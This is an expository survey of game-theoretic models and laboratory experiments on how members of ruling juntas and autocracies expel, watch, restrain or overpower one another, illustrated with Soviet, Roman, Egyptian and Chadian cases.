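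If the members' powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the group expels its weakest member instead. The three weaker members hold 13 of the 23 units of power, so together they could expel the strongest. But the member with 7 would then be stronger than the other two combined, so they will not help him do it. The only trio in which nobody holds more than half the power is the members with 4, 7 and 10, and they expel the member with 2. The strongest member is therefore in danger only if the others are matched evenly enough that none of them would dominate after he was expelled.

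Some groups of four survive intact. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of four members with power 20, 11, 7 and 3. The strongest member has just under half the total. If any two others helped him expel the fourth, he would then have a majority and could expel them too. The other three could expel him together, but the second strongest would then have a majority and expel the two weakest, so those two have reason to keep him in the group.

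### Group size and sudden deaths

When members have nearly equal power, the outcome depends only on how many there are. A group of three is stable, so three members will expel the rest of any larger group in which they have more than half the power. Groups of four and five are therefore unstable. So are groups of six, because unless the powers balance exactly, some three members will slightly outweigh the other three. In a group of seven, three members have only about three-sevenths of the power, and the subgroups large enough to win have four, five or six members and would not last, so seven is stable. By the same argument, the next stable size is 15, and each later one is twice the previous size plus one.

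A stable group can therefore break up after a single death. If one of seven near-equals dies, three of the remaining six expel the other three. If one of three dies, the survivors are an unequal pair. Crassus's death left Rome with such a pair, Caesar and Pompey. The model predicts that they would fight at once, but their war began three and a half years later.

Adding a member can also cause an expulsion. Suppose a newcomer with a power of 4.5 joins three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The stable trio with the least total power is now 3, 4 and 4.5, and its members expel the one with 5. The strongest member of a balanced trio therefore has good reason to oppose enlarging it.

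A stricter rule for expulsion doesn't necessarily protect the weakest member. Suppose three members have power of 3, 4 and 5, and expelling anyone takes more than two-thirds of the group's total power. The two stronger members together have 75 per cent, so they can expel the weakest. Neither could then expel the other, since the stronger would have only 56 per cent of the remaining power, so they go ahead. Under the old threshold, the member with 5 could then have expelled the member with 4, who therefore had reason to keep the weakest in the group.

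### The answer to Tullock

Tullock assumed that when a member of a junta tries to take over and fails, the others expel him. Suppose three members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and the strongest tries to seize power and fails. If the other two expel him, the weakest will be left alone with a stronger partner. The weakest therefore has the most to lose from the expulsion, and if he thinks ahead to what it makes likely, he will want to keep the plotter in the group.

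Myopic members, who look only at the immediate gain, behave as Tullock expected. The 3 and the 4 start with 25 and 33 per cent of the benefits, and expelling the 5 raises their shares to 43 and 57 per cent. The 4 then expels the 3. In any larger group, expulsions continue in the same way until one person is left, not necessarily the one who was strongest at the start.

The reply to Tullock is weaker than it looks, because the model has no failed attempts to seize power. The side with more power always wins, so a member on the weaker side never tries. A real plotter who fails may lose his troops and friends, which would make him a much less useful ally against the remaining strong man. If his colleagues always kept him on, he could also try again at little risk.

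*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a later survey of the wider literature by two of the economists who built the model, cites work by Newson and Trebbi, who object to describing leadership struggles as "winner-take-all". They find that many nondemocratic regimes are typically a balance among factions that cannot defeat one another. This finding is evidence against Tullock's generalisation, but it doesn't establish that fear of being next keeps the balance. Factions may also hold back because they would suffer heavy losses in a fight or because they are unsure who would win. Experimenters have tested whether people reason as farsighted members should.

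### A Politburo of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20

The three economists illustrate their model with an imaginary five-man Politburo whose members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, with the strongest representing Stalin. He has just under half the total of 42, so the other four could expel him with their combined 22. But the member with 10 protects Stalin because he knows the three weakest would expel him next, as in the four-member example above. If any of the other four dies, Stalin has more than half the remaining power and rules alone. If Stalin dies first, the three weakest can expel the member with 10.

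By one count, 40 people sat on the Politburo between 1919 and 1952, and 28 of them had died by the end of the period. The Politburo itself had decided to execute 17 of them. Two more killed themselves, one died in prison soon after his arrest, and an assassin killed another. Of the 12 survivors, 11 still held top positions after Stalin's death. The other, Grigory Petrovsky, was the only member who had left the Politburo and lived. Losing a seat under Stalin was often fatal, which gave members a strong reason to think ahead.

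Beria is the 10 in this account. He was the most dangerous man left after Stalin died, and his weaker colleagues arrested him less than four months later. The model offers a plausible reason why his friendliness towards them did not protect him. Anyone who sided with him would have ended up at his mercy, whatever he promised.

But the economists chose the numbers after they knew the result, and small changes to the numbers alter the model's prediction. If the second-strongest of the four survivors has a power of 8 instead of 5, the powers are 3, 4, 8 and 10. The lightest stable trio is then 3, 8 and 10, which removes the man with 4 and keeps Beria. Someone judging by official rank in March 1953 might not have given Beria the 10, since Malenkov ranked first and briefly held the two most important posts.

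The model also needs new numbers to fit each later event. The remaining members, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, should have been safe from one another, yet Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955 and Khrushchev defeated most of the others in 1957. In the model, Beria's colleagues expel him to enlarge their own shares, but according to the records, they feared what he might do with the police and its files if they waited. The model cannot represent this fear because it leaves out future changes in power.

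The deaths of less powerful members fit the model even less well. The economists connect the executions of the late 1930s with the suicides of two leaders, Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze. Tomsky had already lost his Politburo seat in 1930. If Stalin was stronger than all his colleagues combined after 1934, as Gill believes, one more death could not have changed the balance of power. When Andrei Zhdanov, another senior member, died in 1948, Stalin kept most of the Politburo in place, although in the example the member with a power of 20 would have expelled everyone else.

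The example therefore fits Beria's fall but does little to explain it. A real test would require measuring each man's power from evidence available before any removal, predicting who would be removed next, and repeating this for many ruling groups.

### When the stronger side can lose

Polborn and Polborn keep the three-member group but make fights uncertain. If the attackers have combined power *a* and the defenders *d*, the attackers win with probability

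a^α / (a^α + d^α)

where α measures how decisive superior power is. If α is 1, a side with twice the power wins two fights in three. If α is 2, it wins four in five, and as α becomes very large it almost always wins, as in the original model.

A member who expects his partner to turn on him may now join an attack anyway, because he might win the fight between them. The group of 3, 4 and 5, which was stable when victory was certain, is no longer stable with α equal to 2. The 4 and the 5 together beat the 3 with probability 81/90, or 0.9, and the 4 then beats the 5 with probability 16/41, or 0.39. The 4 therefore has a 0.35 chance of ending up with everything, slightly more than the third he gets in peace.

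Near-equality is now the worst case. If three members are exactly equal and α is 2, two of them can defeat the third four times in five and then fight each other on even terms. Each attacker can expect 0.4 of the total instead of a third. In the original model, the slightly weaker partner is deterred because he would be certain to lose the second fight. When fights are uncertain, his disadvantage lowers his odds only slightly.

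When superior power is more decisive, for example when α is 4, the middle member becomes the main threat. The 3 now refuses to plan an attack with the 4, since his chance of winning both fights is only 0.19 and peace gives him 0.25. But the 4 can attack the 5 without the 3's agreement. The 3 then joins the attack, because staying out would lower his chance to 0.15, as he would probably face the 5 next. The 4 now has a 0.60 chance of finishing alone, even though he was not the strongest and nobody else wanted a fight.

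Polborn and Polborn find that most distributions of power among three people are unstable. The few stable ones occur at intermediate values of α, usually when the two weaker members together are barely stronger than the third. A distribution that is stable at one value of α may be unstable at another. They also prove that their method, if anything, overstates stability compared with games that fix an order of play and give each member at least one chance to start a conflict.

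They use the Soviet leadership of the 1920s as an illustration. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin against Trotsky, and he removed them next. In the original model, farsighted people in their position would never have joined him, because they would have foreseen their own removal. In the version with uncertainty, joining him could have been a reasonable gamble. But Zinoviev and Kamenev may not have looked ahead, or may have underrated Stalin, and the sequence of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

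Octavian's removal of Lepidus is another of the paper's examples. In the model, when a group has two strong members and one weak one, the strongest may attack the weakest while the other stays out. This fits Antony's absence reasonably well, although he was busy with Parthia and may not have had much choice. The model also leaves the survivors' relative power unchanged after a fight, whereas Octavian took over most of Lepidus's soldiers.

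These results assume that people care only about the average outcome and that fighting destroys nothing. In the example where α is 2, the 4 gains less than two percentage points on average by accepting a 65 per cent chance of losing everything. Few people would take that bet, especially if losing meant death, as Polborn and Polborn acknowledge. When α is 4, the 4 has a more tempting opportunity, which even a quite cautious person would take.

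Losses from fighting can make a group more stable or less. They may stop two partners from fighting each other, as in the earlier example, but two members who can live in peace have less to fear from removing a third. Polborn and Polborn describe a group with powers of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and an α of 2.2, which is stable if fighting destroys nothing. They then assume that a fight between evenly matched sides destroys more than a one-sided fight. The strongest member can now attack the weakest, destroying about 3 per cent of the benefits of office. A further fight between the two survivors would destroy 38 per cent, so they would rather share. The middle member expects this and therefore lets the attack happen.

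### Known and fixed powers

A member will protect the third from expulsion only if he knows that he would be next. Suppose three members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. If the two weaker members each believe that he is the stronger of the two, both will gladly help expel the strongest. It is easy to misjudge a colleague's strength, as Stalin's and Khrushchev's rivals found.

*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models rivals who invest in power over time to improve their chances in conflicts over resources. Closely matched rivals keep investing because a little extra power helps most in an even contest, and this can keep them level. Someone far ahead or far behind has less reason to invest, so a large gap tends to last. Depending on where the rivals start, the result can be equality, oligarchy or dictatorship, but equality always becomes unstable once there are enough competitors.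 The paper is about families and social groups within whole societies, so its results do not transfer directly to a junta. They do suggest that continued investment in power, as well as fear of being removed next, could keep three rivals equal, though a sudden change, such as one partner gaining much better AI, could end that balance.

A person's power also rarely disappears when they are expelled. In an older model by Niou and Ordeshook, which Polborn and Polborn discuss, winners can take over a victim's resources. A group is stable only if one member controls exactly half of the total, because neither that member nor the others combined can then defeat the other side. Such an exact balance would be difficult to reach and even more difficult to maintain.

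Giving up power may sometimes save a threatened member. Polborn and Polborn mention Fan's extension of the original model, in which members can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance believable. In the group with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest man could cut his power to 4.5. The lightest stable trio would then be 3, 4 and 4.5, and the member with 5 would be removed. But the cut has to be real and permanent. Caesar's offers in 49 BC to give up most of his legions were less reassuring because he could recall his veterans.

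Binding agreements change the problem more fundamentally. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) studies players, such as countries linking their carbon markets, who sign enforceable agreements and share a total gain that is largest when everyone takes part. Once the players reach an agreement that includes everyone, they never leave it, even if any one of them is free to cancel. Three players almost surely reach such an agreement. But in this model nobody can gain by seizing another's share, and members can quit an agreement but not be expelled from it. Members of a junta have neither protection unless someone outside it can enforce their deal.

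### Voting rules that preserve themselves

Members can also remove one another from power without force, by voting to take away colleagues' votes. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, asks which voting rules would survive if members could use the current rule to replace it. In the model, each voter prefers whichever rule is more likely to produce the result he wants in future votes.

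Suppose five people decide by majority, and each expects every future vote to be like five independent coin tosses. Each member then expects to get the result he wants 68.75 per cent of the time. If three of them vote to count only their own votes from then on, they have a majority and the change passes. Each of the three can now expect to get his way 75 per cent of the time, and each of the other two 50 per cent of the time.

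The three now make no further changes, because replacing their rule takes two votes and no other rule would make two of them both better off. Any two who agree already get their way. When two disagree, a different rule could help one only by hurting the other.

Gafni proves that only three kinds of rule always survive in this way:

- dictatorship;
- majority rule among three particular members, whether or not the group has others;
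- a rule that gives one member a veto but requires him to win over at least one of certain colleagues.

The result covers rules under which extra support never defeats a motion and unanimous votes always prevail. The rule must survive any expectation about future votes that all members share. Indifferent voters must support the existing rule, and nobody looks more than one step ahead.

The condition about indifferent voters is crucial because, if they may vote for change and everyone expects future votes to be coin tosses, only dictatorship survives. Under three-member majority rule, for example, two members could vote to let either of them pass a motion alone. Each would still get his way 75 per cent of the time, so neither would lose by the change, and small favours or boredom might be enough to make them end majority rule.

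Looking further ahead helps, as it does in the model of expulsions. Gafni used a computer to search for rules that voters in groups of four and five would keep because they foresaw where a change would lead. The search found some rules that short-sighted voters would have abandoned, including some that divided influence more evenly.

A separate rule for amendments gives stronger protection. If changing the voting rule requires unanimity, ordinary majority rule survives in any group with an odd number of voters, whatever they expect of future votes, provided indifferent voters favour the existing rule. Gafni is wary of relying on this, because ordinary votes often control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and whoever wins them may be able to ignore the amendment rule. Organisations that run on blockchains motivated the work. Their software can carry out the result of a vote automatically,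 whereas a junta needs people to carry out its decisions. In Chile, for example, the colleagues whose veto bound Pinochet also commanded the navy, the air force and the police.

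## Models of how a leader gains power over colleagues

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, members expel one another openly and their powers never change. Stalin and Khrushchev instead endangered their colleagues by staying in the group and gradually taking over its appointments and its police. Svolik first modelled this process in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), and his later book develops the model.

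### Hidden grabs and risky rebellions

The model has a leader and a ruling coalition of allies who share the benefits of office with him. It repeats the same steps:

1. The leader decides whether to use his position to take some of his allies' power.
2. The allies cannot see what he did. They see only signs, such as an unexplained dismissal, which may appear even when he has taken nothing.
3. They decide whether to rebel. Rebellion is their only deterrent, and it may fail.
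4. If a grab succeeds, the leader starts the next round stronger, and a rebellion is less likely to work.

Two inequalities capture the main logic in simplified form. Let *p* be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, *W* what success would be worth to the allies, and *s* what they keep if they stay loyal. If a failed rebellion leaves them with nothing, they rebel only when

pW > s

The leader compares what he would gain from a grab, *g*, with what he would lose if overthrown, *L*. Suppose the allies rebel whenever they see a warning sign, which appears with probability *q* if he has made a grab and *f* if he has not. He holds back when

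(q − f)pL > g

Only the difference between *q* and *f* matters, because even an honest leader runs some risk of a rebellion. If *q* is 0.6, *f* is 0.1, *p* is 0.6 and *L* is 60, the expected loss from a grab is 18, and a leader who would gain 15 from it holds back. If *p* falls to 0.48, the expected loss drops to 14.4 and he goes ahead.

### Three small grabs

The numbers in this example are invented. The allies get 50 from a successful rebellion and 0 from a failed one. They start with a share of 40, which the leader reduces in three steps.

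| | Allies' share if they stay loyal | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Value of rebelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first grab | 35 | 0.60 | 30 |
| After the second | 30 | 0.55 | 27.5 |
| After the third | 25 | 0.48 | 24 |

The allies tolerate each grab because they do better at that point by staying loyal than by rebelling. But they end up with 25, although rebelling after the first grab was worth 30. They would have rebelled if the leader had cut their share from 40 to 25 in one step, while a rebellion still had a 0.60 chance of success.

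These allies are myopic. Farsighted allies who could see every grab would rebel after the second one, because 27.5 is better than the 25 they would soon be left with. The leader would expect this and stop at 35, provided he preferred keeping his share to a fight he would probably lose. Foresight therefore protects the allies only if they can detect the second grab.

Suppose they cannot, and the leader may have secretly cut their share from 40 to 25. They see a warning sign, with the same *q* and *f* as before. If they had thought he was as likely to cheat as not, they should now be 86 per cent sure that he has. Staying loyal is then worth about 27, so they rebel. If they had thought the chance of his cheating was one in ten, they should now be only 40 per cent sure. Staying loyal is then worth 34, so they do nothing.

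A leader with a good reputation can therefore cheat more safely. But if his allies expect him to exploit this, they become suspicious again and may overthrow him even if he has taken nothing.

### From contested to established autocracy

Svolik calls a regime a contested autocracy while the leader's allies can credibly threaten to remove him, and an established autocracy once they no longer can. In the simplified version, the change comes when *pW* falls to the least that the leader would have to pay his allies anyway to keep them from retiring. If that minimum is 5 and *W* is 50, the change comes when *p* falls to 0.1. He has to pay them extra to prevent a rebellion only while *p* is above that level.

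The leader in the illustration is still well short of that point after his third grab. His allies would rebel if he cut their share to 20 without weakening them further.

In the chapter "And Then There Was One!", Svolik quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who divides Soviet history into only two periods, oligarchy and dictatorship, based on who held supreme authority. In Khlevniuk's view, dictatorship existed only under Stalin. Khrushchev's removal in 1964 fits this division.

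To cross the boundary, a leader needs a series of power grabs that his allies miss, tolerate or fail to reverse. Cheung puts more weight on the leader's own strategy, and adds that allies can act together only once they agree that he is a threat. The leader is therefore safest starting with steps that hardly seem to change the balance of power.

Cheung's main example is Anwar Sadat, who became president of Egypt in 1970. Powerful colleagues thought they could manage him, and Henry Kissinger called him a "political clown". Over six years he weakened and then dismantled the ruling party by targeting the individuals who ran it. But he acted less cautiously in May 1971. When several of his main rivals resigned together to put pressure on him, he took the large and very visible step of having them arrested. Their badly judged challenge gave him the opportunity, so luck and his opponents' mistakes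 mattered too.

Even an established ruler depends on subordinates for information. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, point out that a ruler who relies on what only an adviser knows is in effect sharing power with him. In their model, a ruler who represses his opponents can expect worse treatment if he loses power, so he fears betrayal more. He then chooses less competent advisers, who give worse advice but are more loyal, partly because they cannot tell when betraying him would benefit them. A ruler may thus escape his colleagues' control but become more likely to make a disastrous mistake.

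### Councils that let allies watch the leader

If the problem is that leaders grab power in secret, their allies should benefit from seeing more of what they do. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model a leader who promises his allies a fixed share of the benefits of ruling. There is plenty to share in a good year and nothing in a crisis, but only the leader knows which kind of year it is. When he gives his allies nothing, they can't tell whether there was nothing to share or he kept their portion.

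Without a council, a leader's allies have to threaten rebellion whenever he fails to pay them, since otherwise he could claim a crisis every year. An honest leader may therefore lose office because of a bad harvest. If a council or party committee regularly reviews spending and major decisions, the allies can recognise a real crisis and threaten rebellion only when he has cheated. An honest leader is then safer in office, so he has more to lose by cheating.

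Let δ be the weight the leader gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. A δ of 1 means that he values them equally. If *a* is the allies' total share in a good year, π the chance of a good year and φ the chance that a rebellion succeeds, he keeps his promise when δ is at least

- a / [a + φ(π − a)] without a council;
- a / [a + πφ(1 − a)] with one.

Suppose *a* is 0.4, π is 0.6 and φ is 0.5. The leader needs a δ of at least 0.80 to keep his promise without a council but only 0.69 with one, so a leader whose δ is 0.75 keeps it only if there is a council. If φ falls to 0.1, the two thresholds rise to 0.95 and 0.92, and the same leader cheats in either case. With a council, the allies can still see exactly what he takes, but they can do very little about it.

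Boix and Svolik also work out how many allies a rebellion needs. Let κ be the share of all political power that a coalition must have to govern, and λ the share that the leader holds personally. The fraction of his allies who must defect is

(2κ − 1) / (κ − λ)

If κ is 0.6 and λ is 0.2, half of the allies must defect for a rebellion to succeed. If λ rises to 0.35, 80 per cent must defect. Each ally also has to guess what the others will do, and in the model he demands a better offer from a challenger as the required fraction rises. If the leader's pay and the penalty for a failed rebellion stay the same, an increase from 50 to 80 per cent raises the offer he demands by 60 per cent.

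When the leader's share λ reaches 0.4, replacing him requires every ally to defect. Above 0.4, no coalition can govern without him, but he still needs some allies until his share reaches 0.6. In this model, a leader therefore becomes impossible to replace before he can rule alone. Between those points he still needs his colleagues, and they may not realise that they have lost their main protection.

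### The Politburo with and without Stalin

Boix and Svolik test their argument on the Soviet Politburo. Its formal rules barely changed between the purges of 1936–38 and Stalin's death, but he made the main decisions with a smaller group he chose himself. They argue that the Politburo stopped working because its members could no longer threaten him.

The rules could have decayed for some other reason, so one way to test the explanation is to look at times when the balance of power between Stalin and his associates shifted. During the Second World War, his associates regained some independence in running their departments, and he attacked several of them soon after the war. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was ill and often away from Moscow, the others met without him about 40 times a year. These meetings had fixed members, agendas and committees, and the group kept much of this system after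 he died.

The second episode is the better evidence, since his colleagues did not cause his illness, but it still does not show that they could have removed him. They may have met regularly because somebody had to run the government and because orderly meetings were easier without him there to disrupt them.

The statistical evidence is more indirect. Boix and Svolik find that legislatures in dictatorships appear and disappear partly with export concentration and the end of the Cold War. They treat both as signs of shifts in power between rulers and allies, but both could affect legislatures in other ways. By their count, most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party, so the existence of such a body is weak evidence that anyone in it can restrain the leader.

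### Why a leader might want a court

Allies benefit from being able to watch and punish the leader, but he may benefit too. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who needs captains to fight for him but can reward them only after he wins. By then he needs them less, so he is tempted not to reward them. If he deals with each captain separately, he loses only that captain's support by cheating him.

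Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, give a simpler version with two supporters, whom they call notables. The leader faces two challenges. He survives each one for certain if both notables fight, with probability λ if one does, and not at all if neither does. (This λ is a different quantity from Boix and Svolik's.)

Suppose each fight costs a notable 8, and she receives 10 if the leader survives both challenges. Fighting twice is then worthwhile only if he also pays her 6 after the first. Survival is worth 15 to the leader, and λ is 0.7. If he pays both notables, he keeps 15 − 12 = 3. If he secretly cheats one, the other still fights, and he can expect 0.7 × 15 − 6 = 4.5. Both notables can foresee that he does better by cheating, so neither can count on being paid enough to fight for him.

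Now suppose the two supporters meet in a council and compare what they have received from the leader. If he cheats either of them, both refuse to fight and he gets nothing. The council makes him easier to punish, but he benefits from it because paying both supporters is now his best choice, so both can trust him.

With these numbers, the council helps only if λ is between 0.6 and 0.8. A weaker leader needs both notables so much that he pays them even without a council. A stronger leader can rely on each notable to fight in the second round, however he has treated the other.

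Myerson's fuller model has any number of captains, and its odds of victory follow the same kind of formula as Polborn and Polborn's. He proves that a leader who deals with each captain separately would always benefit from a larger force than he can credibly promise to keep. A court partly solves this problem by bringing the captains together, where even one man's unexpected absence can warn the rest. Oligarchies are weaker than monarchies in his model because norms of equality make supporters more expensive to recruit. A group of equals might therefore accept a predominant leader to beat outside rivals, even if no member is plotting against the others.

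Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations could have so much influence when the stakes are this high. They think a rebellion depends mainly on the actual distribution of power and what each ally stands to gain. The two explanations are hard to separate because a politician's power depends partly on whether people expect others to follow him, as it did when Central Committee members waited to see who was winning in June 1957.

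### Sharing power with a future attacker

In the models discussed so far, stronger allies make power sharing easier. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argues that they can also make it impossible, because a deal that arms a rival may leave the ruler worse off than a fight would.

Suppose control of the state is worth 100 and a fight would destroy 20 of it. A rival has an even chance of winning, so if the ruler refuses to share and they fight, each can expect 40. If a deal would raise the rival's chance to 0.7, he must receive at least 0.7 × 80 = 56 to stay peaceful. This leaves the ruler with 44, so he agrees. But if the deal would raise the rival's chance to 0.8, the rival must receive at least 64, leaving the ruler at most 36, so the ruler would rather fight now.

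Both men would do better with a 55 to 45 split than by fighting, but the rival cannot credibly promise to be content with 55 once he is stronger. He therefore has a commitment problem, as the ruler does. He also has a reason to accept temporary payments while he waits for a deal that will strengthen him. The ruler may then gamble on delaying that deal, and sometimes the rival loses patience and revolts.

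In Chad, a peace agreement in 1979 divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties, which were supposed to merge their forces. Before they did, the defence minister, Hissène Habré, attacked the government with his own troops, and he took power in 1982. Paine notes that across Africa, ethnic groups with posts in the central government launch coups more often than excluded groups, and succeed more often. Many rulers keep the defence ministry for themselves or their own party.

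The danger depends on who receives the weapons. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power and credibly threaten to remove one who does not. This argument fits the Chilean junta better than the coalition in Chad, where each member had a private force.

*Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) combines the ruler's temptation to grab power with the opposition's temptation to strike first. The ruler gets opportunities to grab power when the opposition is temporarily unable to fight, and circumstances such as geography and military technology set a limit on how strong he can become. If that limit is neither very high nor very low, the two sides can settle on a lower one. The ruler stops there because the opposition would fight if he went further. Several lower limits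 may work equally well, as long as both sides expect the same one to hold.

Raising the upper limit can make the ruler easier to restrain, because his opponents have more to fear from letting a power grab pass, which makes their threat to fight more believable. But the agreement remains fragile, because if each side suspects that the other will not respect it, both have reason to act on the suspicion, and they fight even though a peaceful arrangement was available. Luo also finds that communication helps the two sides avoid mutual suspicion but makes it much harder for the ruler to commit himself to restraint. In Boix and Svolik's account, by contrast, better information always helps.

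### Compared with open expulsions

In the models of hidden power grabs, a member can lose most of his influence without losing his seat, which cannot happen in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The hidden-grab models also allow for shifts in power and failed rebellions, so they better account for Beria's early arrest and the years that passed between Crassus's death and the war between Caesar and Pompey.

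Unlike Svolik's model, the expulsion model assumes that everyone already knows everyone else's strength, so a council that reveals more would make no difference. In the expulsion model, being strong can also be dangerous, since members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 will expel a fourth with 10, whereas Svolik's leader becomes safer with every increase in power. Dictators' risk of removal declines over time, which favours Svolik's model, although weak leaders falling early could produce the same pattern.

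Svolik's model assumes that the allies will share the rewards of a successful rebellion, and it leaves out what they might do to one another afterwards. This omission matters a great deal in a small group, such as a group of three, where the leader has only two allies.

Suppose three members start with powers of 3, 4 and 5, and the strongest slowly increases his to 6.9. The other two still have 7 between them and could expel him. But the member with 4 would then expel the member with 3, so in Svolik's terms *W* is zero for the weakest, and he refuses to rebel however good the odds. Once the leader's power passes 7, he can expel both of the others. The fear of being expelled next, which kept the three together while their powers were fixed, now protects the member who is growing stronger.

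## Laboratory experiments on alliances and elimination

In the model of open expulsions, no two of three members will expel the third, because the weaker of the two knows he would be expelled next. An experiment with 132 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii, published in 2019, tested whether people think this far ahead.

### Powers of 20, 35 and 45

In each game, the computer put the students into groups of three and gave them powers of 20, 35 and 45 at random. It then picked one player to propose who should stay in. If players with more than half of the group's power agreed, anyone excluded got nothing, and the remaining players repeated the process. The game ended when all the remaining players agreed to stay together, when every proposal had failed or when only one player remained. The survivors divided $5 in proportion to their power.

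| Who is left | The 20 gets | The 35 gets | The 45 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $1.00 | $1.75 | $2.25 |
| 20 and 35 | $1.82 | $3.18 | 0 |
| 20 and 45 | $1.54 | 0 | $3.46 |
| 35 and 45 | 0 | $2.19 | $2.81 |
| One player | $5 or 0 | $5 or 0 | $5 or 0 |

The screen showed what each possible group would earn if it lasted, but players had to work out whether it would last. Farsighted players should always end up in the top row.

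The students played up to 15 games in each of 11 sessions, with new partners for each game. The first two games were unpaid practice. No player was eliminated in about 30 per cent of the paid games up to the eighth, and in about 40 per cent of the later ones. In the first few paid games, one player took everything in at least half of the groups.

### The weakest player's mistake

Player 20 is weaker than both other players, so each of them wants him as a partner. If he always refuses, only players 35 and 45 can form a pair, and player 35, as the weaker of the two, has the same reason to refuse.

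When the 35 opened a game by inviting the 20, the weakest player, into a pair, the 20 accepted 39 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of those pairs ended with the 35 alone. The 35 lost little when the 20 refused, since all three players usually stayed in. Inviting the 20 earned the 35 an average of $2.84, compared with $1.80 for proposing that everyone stay. A 35 who fully understood the game therefore had good reason to attack, because he could expect some of the 20s not to understand it.

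In about a third of their opening proposals, the 20s made the mistake uninvited by asking the 35 to form a pair. The 35 nearly always accepted, and then eliminated them 79 per cent of the time. These proposals earned the 20 an average of 42 cents, compared with 64 cents for proposing that all three stay. Even so, 38 per cent of the games that opened with a proposal to keep all three ended with a single winner.

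The researchers also sorted the students by the strategy that best matched their choices. About 44 per cent mostly played as the theory predicts, 23 per cent were consistently short-sighted, and 33 per cent took advantage of short-sighted partners. The short-sighted group was large enough to make one-person outcomes common.

A player who wants all three to stay may be fair-minded rather than farsighted, and it is hard to tell which from the opening proposals. Within the pairs, however, most of the stronger partners took the whole pot as soon as they could, so fairness probably explains only a small part of the results.

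### Practice and larger prizes

The weakest players learned the most. The share of their opening proposals that would have kept everyone rose from 41 per cent early on to 76 per cent later, and they accepted fewer invitations from the 35 player. Across all roles, the share of myopic students fell from 29 to 19 per cent.

The 35s invited the 20 into a pair in 73 per cent of their openings both early and late, because this still paid better than keeping everyone in. The 45s became more willing to keep all three, as the advantage of inviting the 20 shrank from $1.76 to 63 cents. But the group became safer with experience mainly because the 20, its weakest member, learned to refuse these invitations.

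Before the last game, the experimenters announced a pot of $50 in five sessions and $20 in three, and left it at $5 in the other three. In 62 per cent of the $50 games, all three players stayed, compared with 40 per cent of the games for smaller pots. But only about twenty groups played for $50, and the difference is not statistically significant when each session counts as one observation (p = 0.26), although it is significant in a regression on individual games. The $20 pot seemed to have the opposite effect, since all three players stayed only about 30 per cent of the time.

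The size of the pot makes no difference in the model, because it multiplies every payoff equally. But a cautious person might feel differently about a safe $10, the 20's share of the larger pot, than about a safe $1.

### Allies after a victory

Unlike the Hawaii students, the allies in *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) have a common enemy. Two allies, A and B, compete with an outsider, C, for a prize of 450 points. No one gets back the points they spend on fighting, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the allies win, they either split the prize equally or fight each other for all of it under the same rules.

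The predictions come from working backwards. If the victorious allies fight and each spends *y* points, one more point raises an ally's chance of winning by 1/(4*y*), which is worth 450/(4*y*) points to him. He stops adding points when this gain equals the one point spent, so *y* is 112.5. Since he wins half the time, he can expect 225 − 112.5 = 112.5 points from the fight, half of what he would get by sharing.

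In the first contest, let *X* be the allies' combined spending, *C* the outsider's, and *v* what victory is worth to each ally. One more point raises the allies' chance of winning by *C*/(*X* + *C*)² and the outsider's by *X*/(*X* + *C*)². Both sides stop when

vC / (X + C)² = 1 and 450X / (X + C)² = 1

so *X*/*C* must equal *v*/450. The allies together should spend half as much as the outsider if they will share the prize, and a quarter as much if they will fight over it.

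| What the allies do after winning | Allies' combined spending | Outsider's spending | Allies' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the prize | 50 | 100 | 1 in 3 |
| Fight over the prize | 18 | 72 | 1 in 5 |

The published article reports that allies who expected to fight each other put less into the joint effort. Once they had won, they fought each other harder than strangers did. According to a Max Planck Society press release, *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), allies who were going to share peacefully together spent half as much as the outsider, and those who expected a fight spent even less.

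An earlier working paper, also titled *Brothers in Arms* (2010), reached different conclusions. In its experiment with 240 students in Munich, the two allies together spent about a third of the prize's value, roughly as much as the outsider. They spent no less when they knew they would have to fight each other. Ke and colleagues also found no significant difference between former allies and strangers in that experiment.

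When findings change this much between versions, they probably depend on details of the design or the analysis. The safest conclusion, which both versions support, is that fighting on the same side did not make people gentler with each other afterwards. In the 2010 version, 38 per cent of former allies said they had tried to keep their spending low so that both would earn more, compared with 17 per cent of strangers, but the two groups spent about the same. Heavy spenders were more likely to win the first contest and so reach the second, which could have hidden some goodwill, but allowing for earlier spending did not reveal any.

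### Choosing whether to fight

In that experiment, the rules determined whether victorious allies would fight each other. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) let the allies choose. They split the prize if both voted to, but if only one voted to fight, a fight followed nine times in ten.

An equal split gives each ally 225 points and a fight gives him an expected 112.5, so players who care only about money should never fight. Even an ally with a smaller share should accept anything above a quarter of the prize. But unequal shares made fights more likely, and the disadvantaged players started them even when they could expect to lose money. Their partners anticipated this, and alliances with unequal shares put less effort into beating the outsider as a result.

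In two versions of the experiment, each ally had to declare before the first contest whether he intended to split the prize or fight for it. In one version his partner saw the declaration, and in the other only the experimenters did. Most players who declared publicly promised to split, but fights were no less common.

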